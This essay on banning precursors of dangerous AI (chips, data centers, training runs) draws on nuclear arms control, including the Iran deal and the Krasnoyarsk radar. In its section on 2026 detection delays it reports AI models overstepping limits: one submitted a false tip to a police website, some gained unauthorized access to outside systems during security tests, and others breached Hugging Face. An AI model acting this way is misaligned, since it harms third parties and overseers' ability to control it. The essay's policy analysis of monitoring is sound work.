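# Banning the precursors of dangerous AI: chips, data centers and large training runs

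## Why a ban on the harm itself can come too late

An upstream prohibition bans or limits an earlier step that a dangerous outcome depends on, rather than the outcome itself. Governments have long used this method in arms control, where a treaty may restrict the material for a weapon because nobody could react in time to the finished weapon. In AI policy, the earlier steps, or precursors, are mostly large and physical: specialized chips, the data centers that hold them, and the long training runs that produce new AI systems. Some laws already attach duties to the largest training runs, and several proposals would ban them outright.

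An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which thousands of chips process text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the weights a little at a time. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it needs much less hardware. So most of the effort an outsider could observe happens before there is a finished model whose use could cause harm.

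The more obvious kind of rule forbids the harm itself. Campaigners call such rules red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines them as non-negotiable prohibitions on certain uses and behaviors of AI. For example, nobody may use a model for mass surveillance in public spaces, and a model must refuse to help with a biological weapon, whatever its user's instructions. These rules have the advantage of restricting only what people object to.

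Bans on behaviors can come too late, as the essay acknowledges, because fines and criminal penalties cannot deter a behavior that ends in irreversible loss of human control. The essay therefore proposes that developers prove, before deployment, that a system will not cross the line. It says they probably cannot do this for many systems built on large language models, because the systems' inner workings are opaque and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. It argues that regulators should demand the proof anyway, as they do from the operators of nuclear plants. That position is coherent, but a regulator who held to it would in practice be banning models rather than behaviors, and only after training, when the model file already exists and someone can copy it.

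### The warning margin

Whether a response arrives in time depends on three durations. One is the time from the breach of a rule to irreversible harm, written T below. Detection delay, D, is the time between the breach and the moment someone able to act knows of it. Response time, R, runs from that moment to an action that stops the breach. The warning margin M is what remains:

$$M = T - D - R$$

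If M is negative, the response comes too late.

In an invented example, a state that has agreed not to gather chips for a very large training run secretly starts gathering them. Irreversible harm would come 18 months after the first hidden purchase. Other governments need 4 months to notice and 6 more to force a halt, so the margin is 18 − 4 − 6 = 8 months.

Now suppose, in another invented example, that the rule forbids only the harmful behavior itself. The behavior does its damage in five days, and someone discovers it after two months. Even with an instant response, the margin would be about 5 − 60 = −55 days.

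The chip example leaves more room for error than the behavior example. With chips, the watchers could take 12 months to detect a violation, three times as long as planned, before the margin fell to zero. With behavior, cutting detection from two months to about two weeks would still be too slow, because detection and response together have to fit inside five days. Better monitoring is worth having in both cases, but only the earlier line leaves enough time for it to help.

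T is the shakiest of the three numbers. It should describe the fastest plausible violator, whom nobody has met, and the end point is itself hard to place. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that AI development has no clear points of no return: nobody can say exactly how capable a system will turn out before its developer has trained it, or how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. In terms of the formula, a cautious regulator would put in the low end of the range for T and see whether anything is left. (Nuclear negotiators plan around a close relative of T called breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from the permitted position to enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Building the bomb takes further time, which the figure leaves out.)

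A ban on the harm can still be useful when the margin is negative. The prospect of punishment may deter people, and a company with staff, customers and bank accounts has plenty to lose. But deterrence works on people who know they are about to break a rule, so it does much less to prevent unintended breaches. AI developers reported several unintended actions by their own models in 2026.

### How long detection took in 2026

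Late in the evening of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website and wrote that it might have information on a case, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

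The rest of the timeline comes from the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police department knew nothing about the tip until the company told them on October 7, day 81. Anthropic published its account on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

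The episode is evidence only about delay. The tip did no lasting harm because it landed in the site's spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic describes this and the similar cases in its report as having minimal real-world impact.

The case is fairly informative about delay, though. The detection delay was 72 days for the company, which could correct the model, and 81 days for the police, who could have corrected their files. The spam filter caught the message, but that does not count as detection and shortened neither delay, because no one who could act learned anything from it.

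The figure of two to three months could be too low or too high for a real prohibition. Anthropic owned the model, held the records and had no reason to hide the event from itself, and a foreign inspector would have none of these advantages. But a dedicated monitoring system with a specific rule to enforce would presumably look sooner. The figure reflects current conditions, with a cooperative developer and no one assigned to watch for that particular act.

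A more serious case took longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 records of model activity, missed one incident from January 2026 because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those tests partly by luck in August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and found the incident when they scanned them, about seven months after it happened.

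Finding out who caused an incident can also take longer than detecting it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a security incident. OpenAI said the following week that its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). A week is short by the standards of these cases, but it would still be longer than the whole of T in the invented behavior example above.

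### Why a trained model is hard to undo

Late detection would matter less if officials could put things back as they were. They more or less can with a building or a stockpile of chips, by cutting the power, sealing the doors or taking the chips away. They have no equivalent for a model, because a model is a file, and not an especially large one. By Barnett's figure, the leading models whose weights anyone may download are around one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

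Suppose a developer trains a model, discovers that it is dangerous and deletes it. Other governments would want to know that every copy is gone, and the developer might be unable to prove it even if it is true. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips, and engineers save checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) in case something crashes. Tamper-proof logs of the whole process would help, but a determined party might still recover the weights through indirect physical measurements of the hardware. The developer is better placed to do this than any thief, because the machines are in its own building. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

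From then on, authorities have to watch inference instead of training, which is much harder. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Authorities would have to worry about every small cluster able to run the model, rather than a modest number of enormous sites. They would also have to keep the developer under surveillance in case the weights leaked, without knowing whether a leak had happened before the surveillance began.

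Barnett's broad category of dangerous models includes those that could cause a catastrophe directly, those that could speed up AI research enough to produce such a model, and those that someone could modify into one. Readers who find this too broad will place the point of no return later than Barnett does. The argument about copies holds either way, because it depends on how files behave rather than on what the model can do.

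### From the chip factory to the behavior

The stages that lead to a harmful act by an AI system form a chain:

chip factory → chips → data center → training run → model → behavior

Regulators would have few sites to monitor at the top of the AI chip supply chain. A small number of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for specialized memory and lithography machines. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a secret rival factory is not much of a worry in the near term. Chips are easy to count as they leave the factory but harder to track after a sale, especially when smugglers keep them out of the records. Most of the world's AI computing capacity still ends up in relatively few large data centers, with buildings and power lines that satellites can photograph.

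A training run happens inside a data center, and from outside it can look much like any other heavy use of the same chips. Telling the two apart requires access to the site or monitoring equipment on the hardware, and neither exists yet in a form that rival states would trust. The run produces a model, which leaves no physical trace, and the model's harmful behavior may then happen anywhere and last days or minutes.

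Losing control also becomes harder to reverse at later stages of the chain. Barnett rates the ways governments could lose control by how reversible they are. Losing track of existing chips is rated difficult to reverse, and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible. Advances in training methods, which belong to no single stage, are also rated almost impossible to reverse, but the large increase in difficulty comes between the training run and the model. The training run is therefore the last stage at which a halt leaves behind no finished model that someone could copy and use.

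Limits placed earlier in the supply chain leave more time to prevent harm, but they also restrict more harmless activity. A limit on chip factories, at the top of the chain, would affect translation services, drug research and much ordinary office software, because these run on the same chips that train dangerous models. It would also do nothing about chips already sold.

### Five tests of a good precursor

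Some precursors of dangerous AI, such as electricity and computer science degrees, are not worth prohibiting. An early stage is a good target for a ban to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. It is necessary. If a violator can reach the same result by another route, the ban only moves the activity. A limit on the size of single data centers, for instance, loses force if developers learn to spread one training run across many small ones.
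2. It is slow. The time a violator must spend on this stage and those after it makes up T, so a stage that takes a year is worth far more than one that takes a week.
3. It is visible, preferably to outsiders and without the violator's help. Visibility is what keeps D small.
4. It is rarely harmless. If nearly everyone who reaches the stage has an innocent purpose, the ban will mostly burden innocent people.
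5. It will still be necessary years later. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training computation, so a stage that every developer must pass through today may be optional by the time the rule matters.

Large stocks of advanced chips do well on the first three at present and badly on the fourth, because most of their owners run ordinary businesses. Very large training runs do better on the fourth, because few organizations can afford one, but somewhat worse on visibility. The fifth is a problem for both. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and control through computing hardware would probably become infeasible. That prospect is a reason to let officials revise the limits and not to expect any one limit to last.

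The tests also conflict. Earlier stages in the chain are usually slower and easier to see, but they are nearly always more harmless. A government that cares mostly about catching every violator will therefore choose a different stage from one that worries more about the economic cost, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Two kinds of false positive

Critics of upstream prohibitions often object that they hit the wrong people. The complaint covers two different problems with different cures.

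Over-inclusion is a fault in the rule itself, which forbids or burdens something harmless. If the law bans all training runs above a certain size, a weather service that trains a forecasting model above that size breaks the law. Regulators would be correct to detect a violation, even though the training run is harmless. Legislators can reduce over-inclusion by raising the limit or writing an exemption.

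A false alarm is a fault in the monitoring. The monitors report a breach even though the rule permits what the site is doing, perhaps because a data center that runs a model to answer customers' questions all day draws power in a pattern that resembles training. Better instruments or a follow-up check might fix that, though redrafting the rule won't.

Narrowing a rule to spare harmless activity can make compliance harder to check, which is much of the case for crude rules. A rule that no unregistered site may hold more than a set number of chips also restricts harmless sites, but an inspector can check compliance by counting. If the rule exempts weather models, the inspector has to determine what the chips are computing, which is harder and leaves more room for error.

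False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when violators are rare, even if the monitoring is fairly accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitors watch 1,000 sites, 2 of which are breaking the rule. The monitoring catches a violator 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 5 percent of the time. The monitors should expect 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alarms and 998 × 0.05 = 49.9 false ones, so any given alarm has only about a 3.5 percent chance (1.8 out of 51.7) of being real.

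Any government facing odds like that would investigate before it bombed, sanctioned or even publicly accused anyone, and the investigation would use up some of the warning margin. If inspectors can clear ten sites a month, working through 52 alarms takes a little over five months, and the eight-month margin in the chip example shrinks to less than three. Adding a second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the list to about four sites, of which 1.6 on average would be in violation, but it would also miss a violator somewhat more often.

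The number of sites matters as much as the quality of the instruments. Keep the two violators and the same error rates but watch only 50 sites, and the monitors should expect about four alarms, of which nearly half are real. Few sites to watch is thus a large part of what makes a stage visible in practice, and the factories and giant data centers near the top of the chain have that advantage over the small clusters where a finished model can run. (The arithmetic assumes that the violators are among the sites on the list. A hidden site raises no alarm at all.)

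After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records of model activity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. The first pass only selected records for review, so the 9.2 million were not strictly false alarms. Still, after it had discarded 98 percent of the material, about 2.3 million records remained to be read for every incident. A team of inspectors could not read that many records without software, and a foreign government would first have to persuade the company to hand them over.

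## Nuclear material and the Iran deal

Governments have argued since 1946 about where to draw such a line for nuclear weapons. Drawing it at the explosive material gives more warning than drawing it at the finished bomb, because producing the material from ore takes large plants and a long time. The material is either enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve ordinary power stations, which is why the line has moved back and forth.

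### The 1946 plan

Seven months after Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department proposed controlling the plants that make material for bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected a treaty in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

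Most people know the document as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the official who oversaw the work and the consultant who chaired the board. The report pointed out that rich deposits of uranium and thorium, unlike oil, occur in relatively few places. It argued that the danger of atomic war would stay very great as long as nations competed for these deposits. It proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Nations would keep the safer activities, such as small research reactors.

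Under this plan, a national enrichment plant would itself be a danger signal, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would only have to establish that the plant existed, and other governments would learn of the violation long before the plant could produce a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted "a great measure of security against surprise attack" once the system was fully running, but warned that getting there would take considerable time. The American financier Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, with added punishments that no veto could block. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused, and the plan was never carried out.

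The agreement that most governments did accept, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, placed its ban much closer to the weapon itself. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, provided the country declares the plants and lets the inspectors in.

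### Close to a bomb without breaking a rule

Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist known for his RAND Corporation studies of surprise attack, thought this arrangement defeated its own purpose. His essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" appeared in 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints the essay alongside a study of the Indian case by Roberta Wohlstetter, his wife and collaborator.

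He argued that a country could separate plutonium, say it was for reactor fuel, and store it under inspection while designing and testing the other parts of a bomb. Inspectors would report, correctly, that all the plutonium was in place. The country would break a clear rule only when it removed the plutonium from storage, and by then it might be days from a weapon.

The rules themselves had reduced the warning margin by shortening T, because every step a country may lawfully take is one it no longer has to take after the breach. Better inspection could not fix this, because most of the steps were legal and gave inspectors no violation to report. Wohlstetter wanted governments to leave plutonium in used fuel, where intense radiation makes it hard to steal or process, and he doubted that separating it made commercial sense. Krepon (2009), in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*, called the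 essay prescient.

Congress wrote a similar idea into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Before the United States lets another country reprocess American-supplied fuel, officials must judge whether this would significantly raise the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. The standard is looser than it sounds, because officials may also weigh other factors. In 1988 the United States gave Japan advance consent for decades of reprocessing.

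Exporters also restrict earlier steps toward a bomb. India's test led the main supplier countries to agree on common rules, and since 1978 they have published lists of equipment they will sell only under conditions. The lists cover reactors, enrichment plants and some ordinary industrial goods that could help a hidden program.

### The Agency's numbers

IAEA inspectors use figures for how much nuclear material could be enough for a bomb and how fast someone could turn it into one. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures include an allowance for manufacturing losses, but not a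 large one, since the Nagasaki bomb contained a little over 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the violator already has the necessary workshops, has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out transport and final assembly.

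The Agency should then inspect often enough that detection time roughly matches conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, which sets out the Agency's reasoning. The older edition of the glossary, IAEA (2001), sets goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The last column below subtracts the goal from the conversion time to show how much time would be left if someone took the material just after one inspection and nobody noticed until the next.

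| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal | Time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month | −23 to −20 days |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | −23 to −9 days |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months | −2 to 0 months |
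| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year | −9 to 0 months |

None of the worst cases leaves any time to respond. The typical case is less severe, because a thief who does not know the inspection schedule would on average have less time before the next inspection, and many countries lack the workshops that the estimates assume. The Agency can also lengthen or shorten the intervals, and it now draws up a separate plan for each country. But for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the table supports Wohlstetter. If a country may lawfully stockpile either, monthly inspections cannot guarantee a warning in time.

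Inspectors also have to tell a theft from a measuring error. The Agency's usual planning figures are a false-alarm probability of 5 percent or less and, for its more demanding checks, a detection probability of about 90 percent. (It accepts less elsewhere: the glossary's example for fresh fuel is a 50 percent chance of catching a gross defect.) Those are the error rates from the invented example of 1,000 sites, and they are difficult to achieve in a large plant. Suppose that plutonium measurements have a random error with standard deviation σ. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the alarm must sound only when the books are short by more than 1.645σ. To catch a real loss of 8 kilograms 90 percent of the time, that loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.282σ. So

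$$\sigma \le \frac{8}{1.645 + 1.282} \approx 2.7\ \text{kg}$$

If the error is 1 percent of the material handled, accounting alone can reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium only if the plant processes no more than about 270 kilograms between one stocktaking and the next. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to process about 8,000 kilograms a year, so accounting alone would not reveal such a loss there. Cameras, seals and more frequent partial counts partly make up for this.

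Accounting also covers only what inspectors know about. In the early 1990s the Agency learned of nuclear work at undeclared sites in countries whose declared sites it had been inspecting. It responded with an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. Countries that adopt it must report on their uranium mines and ore-processing plants, which ordinary safeguards don't cover.

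### How the Iran deal bought a year

Iran's enrichment program became public in 2002, when an exile group revealed a large plant under construction at Natanz. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, of which about 10,000 were running, and it had several tons of low-enriched uranium. The Obama administration concluded that it could not get Iran to give up enrichment, so it set out to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90 percent uranium-235) for one bomb. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told the Senate in 2014 that Iran's breakout time was about two months. The administration sought to extend it to at least a year.

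Breakout time depends mainly on two things that an agreement can limit:

$$T_b = \frac{W}{n \times s}$$

Here W is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb, n is the number of centrifuges and s is the work each one does in a year. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 of them a year.

Before the deal, Iran's 10,000 running centrifuges could do about 9,000 units of enrichment work a year. Starting from its large stock of low-enriched uranium, Iran needed roughly 1,500 more units for a bomb, which would have taken about a sixth of a year, or two months.

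The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, cut Iran's enrichment capacity and increased the work it would have to do to make enough uranium for a bomb. For ten years Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 machines, which do about 4,550 units of enrichment work a year. For fifteen years it could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the resulting uranium gas. That stock contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to make most of a bomb's worth from natural uranium. The remaining work comes to roughly 4,400 units, which would take the permitted machines a little under twelve months.

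By this rough calculation the limit on the stock did more than the limit on centrifuges, which got most of the attention. Cutting the machines halved Iran's capacity, while shipping out the uranium tripled the work to be done. (The real estimates were more elaborate. They allowed, for example, for Iran to reinstall machines from storage.)

If inspectors needed one month to notice a dash for a bomb and governments needed six more to stop it, then with breakout time as T, the margin would have been 2 − 1 − 6 = −5 months before the deal and 12 − 1 − 6 = 5 months under it. Both figures are slightly pessimistic, because Iran would still have had to build the weapon.

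Critics objected that a sensible violator would build a small secret plant elsewhere rather than race for a bomb at an inspected one, which would make breakout time at Natanz a poor measure of the danger. The deal partly addressed this by placing monitors for 25 years at uranium mills and for 20 years at workshops making centrifuge parts. A hidden plant would therefore have needed its own secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts, which are considerably harder to arrange than a hidden building.

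The objection about expiry dates was harder to answer. President Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time would shrink almost to zero from about the thirteenth year, once Iran could install better centrifuges. The negotiators had secured a fixed period of warning and hoped that politics would improve before it ended.

### From a year to twelve days

President Trump left the deal in May 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes that Iran was complying at the time. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. It passed the limit on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019, enriched to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. It also cut back the inspectors' access, so D grew while T shrank. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that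 Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in "about 12 days", compared with about a year in 2018.

The drop was so steep because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Producing a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work starting from natural uranium, but only about 60 units starting from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. A group of 174 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 units a year, would do that in less than a month, and a plant of that size is far easier to hide than Natanz. Once a country has a stock of 60 percent uranium, limits on the number of centrifuges offer little protection.

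Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium on the day the bombing started. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. According to Jakes's *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (2026), it could yield nine or ten bombs within a few weeks of processing.

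The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. They also ended the most important inspections, because Iran has kept the Agency out of every bombed site since. The Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by early December 2026 nobody had checked Iran's stock for almost eighteen months. That period included another war, which began in February 2026 and ended with a memorandum in June.

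Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the morning of the bombing. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). According to the same November report to the Agency's board, there was regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where most of the highly enriched uranium is thought to be. Without access, the Agency cannot tell whether any of the vehicles carry uranium.

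Nobody outside Iran can therefore give a trustworthy breakout time for December 2026. It could be many months if the strikes left no working centrifuges, or weeks if Iran has one small plant running near the stock. Experts quoted in August in ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), an Israeli news report, thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. The bombing probably lengthened T but made D impossible to estimate, so it is hard to say whether the margin grew or shrank. Diplomacy was not about to restore access either. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to domestic work.

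### Warning without a response

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, made this point in *After Detection* (1961), when American debate about disarmament was mostly about seismographs and inspection quotas. He argued that a violator worries less about getting caught than about what will happen next. Governments may fail to respond because the evidence is ambiguous, because they have staked their reputation on the treaty and prefer not to see the breach, or because their voters don't want to pay for a response. Britain and France knew in the 1930s that Germany was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, and they did not stop it.

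Iklé's worry is about R in the formula. If other governments never agree on a response, R is infinite, and the margin cannot be positive however early detection comes.

North Korea is the standard example. In 1992 it told the Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon complex, and chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but decided against it, largely because North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, fourteen years after the samples gave the first warning.

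The usual reply is that the fourteen years were worth having. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze, which held for eight years. Work also stopped on two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci estimated that they could have made plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. In 2006 North Korea had a handful of devices, when it might otherwise have had a hundred or more.

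Early detection does seem to have made the freeze possible, since discovery in 2006 would have come too late. But the freeze covered only plutonium, and North Korea was meanwhile buying equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about this in 2002. Within months, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and begun separating plutonium again.

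Iran is a better case for the reply, at least so far. Twenty-four years after the exposure of Natanz, it has no known nuclear weapon. Warning was only part of the reason, along with sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own caution. But the international response has weakened over that time. When the Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers such action unlikely.

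### The dispute over civilian enrichment

A limit on enrichment also restricts countries that only want electricity. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and the same centrifuges could enrich it to the 90 percent used in weapons. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons of their own. Iran argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it the right to enrich too. The treaty protects the use of nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes" but does not mention enrichment, and American governments have generally denied that it includes a right to enrich.

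No limit on centrifuges, however high, would let a country fuel its own power stations and also keep it a year from a bomb. Fueling a large power reactor takes at least 100,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. The 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could run under the 2015 deal would have supplied less than 5 percent of that. Yet a plant big enough to fuel a single reactor could instead enrich natural uranium into material for more than 15 bombs a year.

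Supporters of a strict ban answer that Iran does not need the plants, because Russia supplies the fuel for its one working power reactor at Bushehr. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States and has since built four large reactors. So the financial burden on harmless activity may be fairly small. The harm to national pride and the dependence on foreign suppliers are much larger burdens, and Iran's leaders treat them as the main issue. *Iran's uranium enrichment explained* (Liebergen, 2026) reported in June that Iran was refusing to give up enrichment. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran was also refusing to send its existing stock of enriched uranium abroad.

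To get around the problem, American negotiators suggested in 2025 that a regional consortium enrich uranium for several countries under joint control. This was a more modest version of the authority that the consultants had proposed in 1946. Iran said it was open to the idea as long as the plant was in Iran.

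## Missile-defense radars and the Krasnoyarsk violation

Nuclear negotiators never agreed on an outward sign that would tell a civilian enrichment plant from a military one. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with large radars in the early 1970s, and they partly solved it by making a radar legal or illegal depending on where it stood and which way it faced.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country relied on its ability to strike back after an attack, so a defense on one side would push the other to build enough extra missiles to get through it. A partial defense might also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis and count on its interceptors to stop the enemy's remaining missiles. The treaty let each country defend two small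 areas (only one after 1974) with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each, far too few to stop thousands of warheads.

### Why the treaty limited radars

A limit on interceptors alone would have been hard to check. A country could build hundreds and keep them indoors, and other countries couldn't count them without visiting the factories and warehouses, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* pointed out in 1985.

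A nationwide defense at that time also needed large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets at once. Satellites could photograph these enormous buildings years before the radars worked. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to the US secretary of state, recalled that both sides had recognized the radars as the "long lead time items" in a missile defense. A government breaking out of the treaty would have to start with the radars, giving the other side years to react.

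The negotiators could not simply ban such radars, because both countries used them to watch for an attack and to track satellites. They wrote two narrower rules instead. Under Article VI, any new early-warning radar had to stand "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The other rule appears in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) as Statement F, which limits a phased-array radar's average power P, in watts, multiplied by its antenna area A, in square meters:

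$$P \times A \le 3{,}000{,}000$$

The limit did not apply to radars at the permitted defense sites and test ranges, early-warning radars that complied with Article VI, or radars that tracked objects in space or helped verify treaties. The limit's value came from the smaller of two phased-array radars that the United States was building in North Dakota.

A photograph shows the size of a radar's antenna but not its power. The main Soviet early-warning radar of the 1980s had a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 meters, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). With an antenna of that size, 1,200 square meters, a radar reaches the limit at 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle draws. A radar that has to see missiles thousands of kilometers away emits far more, so anyone who could measure the building could be fairly sure that the radar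 exceeded the limit.

In its letter to President Nixon on the treaty, the State Department (1972) explained the military purpose of the rule about the periphery. An early-warning radar on the border, facing out, can do little to defend the interior because it covers almost none of the country behind it. It is also an easy target early in a war. So that each side could check the other, both governments promised not to interfere with satellites or hide forbidden work from them.

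### A radar in the wrong place

In September 1979, the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars, including one to close a gap in coverage of the northeastern approach. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), cites two former Soviet arms-control experts who wrote that the defense minister and the General Staff chose an inland site near Krasnoyarsk mainly to save money. The Soviet Union would say that it was a space-tracking radar, which Statement F allowed anywhere.

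American analysts first identified the radar in satellite pictures in July 1983. They estimated its age by comparing it with older Soviet radars of the same type. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report since declassified, the new transmitter building looked like one that had been under construction for two to two and a half years, so work had begun in about the first half of 1981. Analysts had missed the site for about two years, even though the larger of its two buildings would be 86 meters high. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night, and cloud did hide the larger building on the day that analysts first saw the smaller one.

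When American diplomats raised the matter that fall, the Soviet side gave the prepared explanation. Podvig thinks the radar would certainly have tracked satellites as well, so the explanation was partly true. But the radar's antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of the other early-warning radars, whereas the older Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at four different angles to cover the whole sky. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988) added that the radar would rarely detect satellites in medium or high orbits and could not follow launches from Soviet test ranges.

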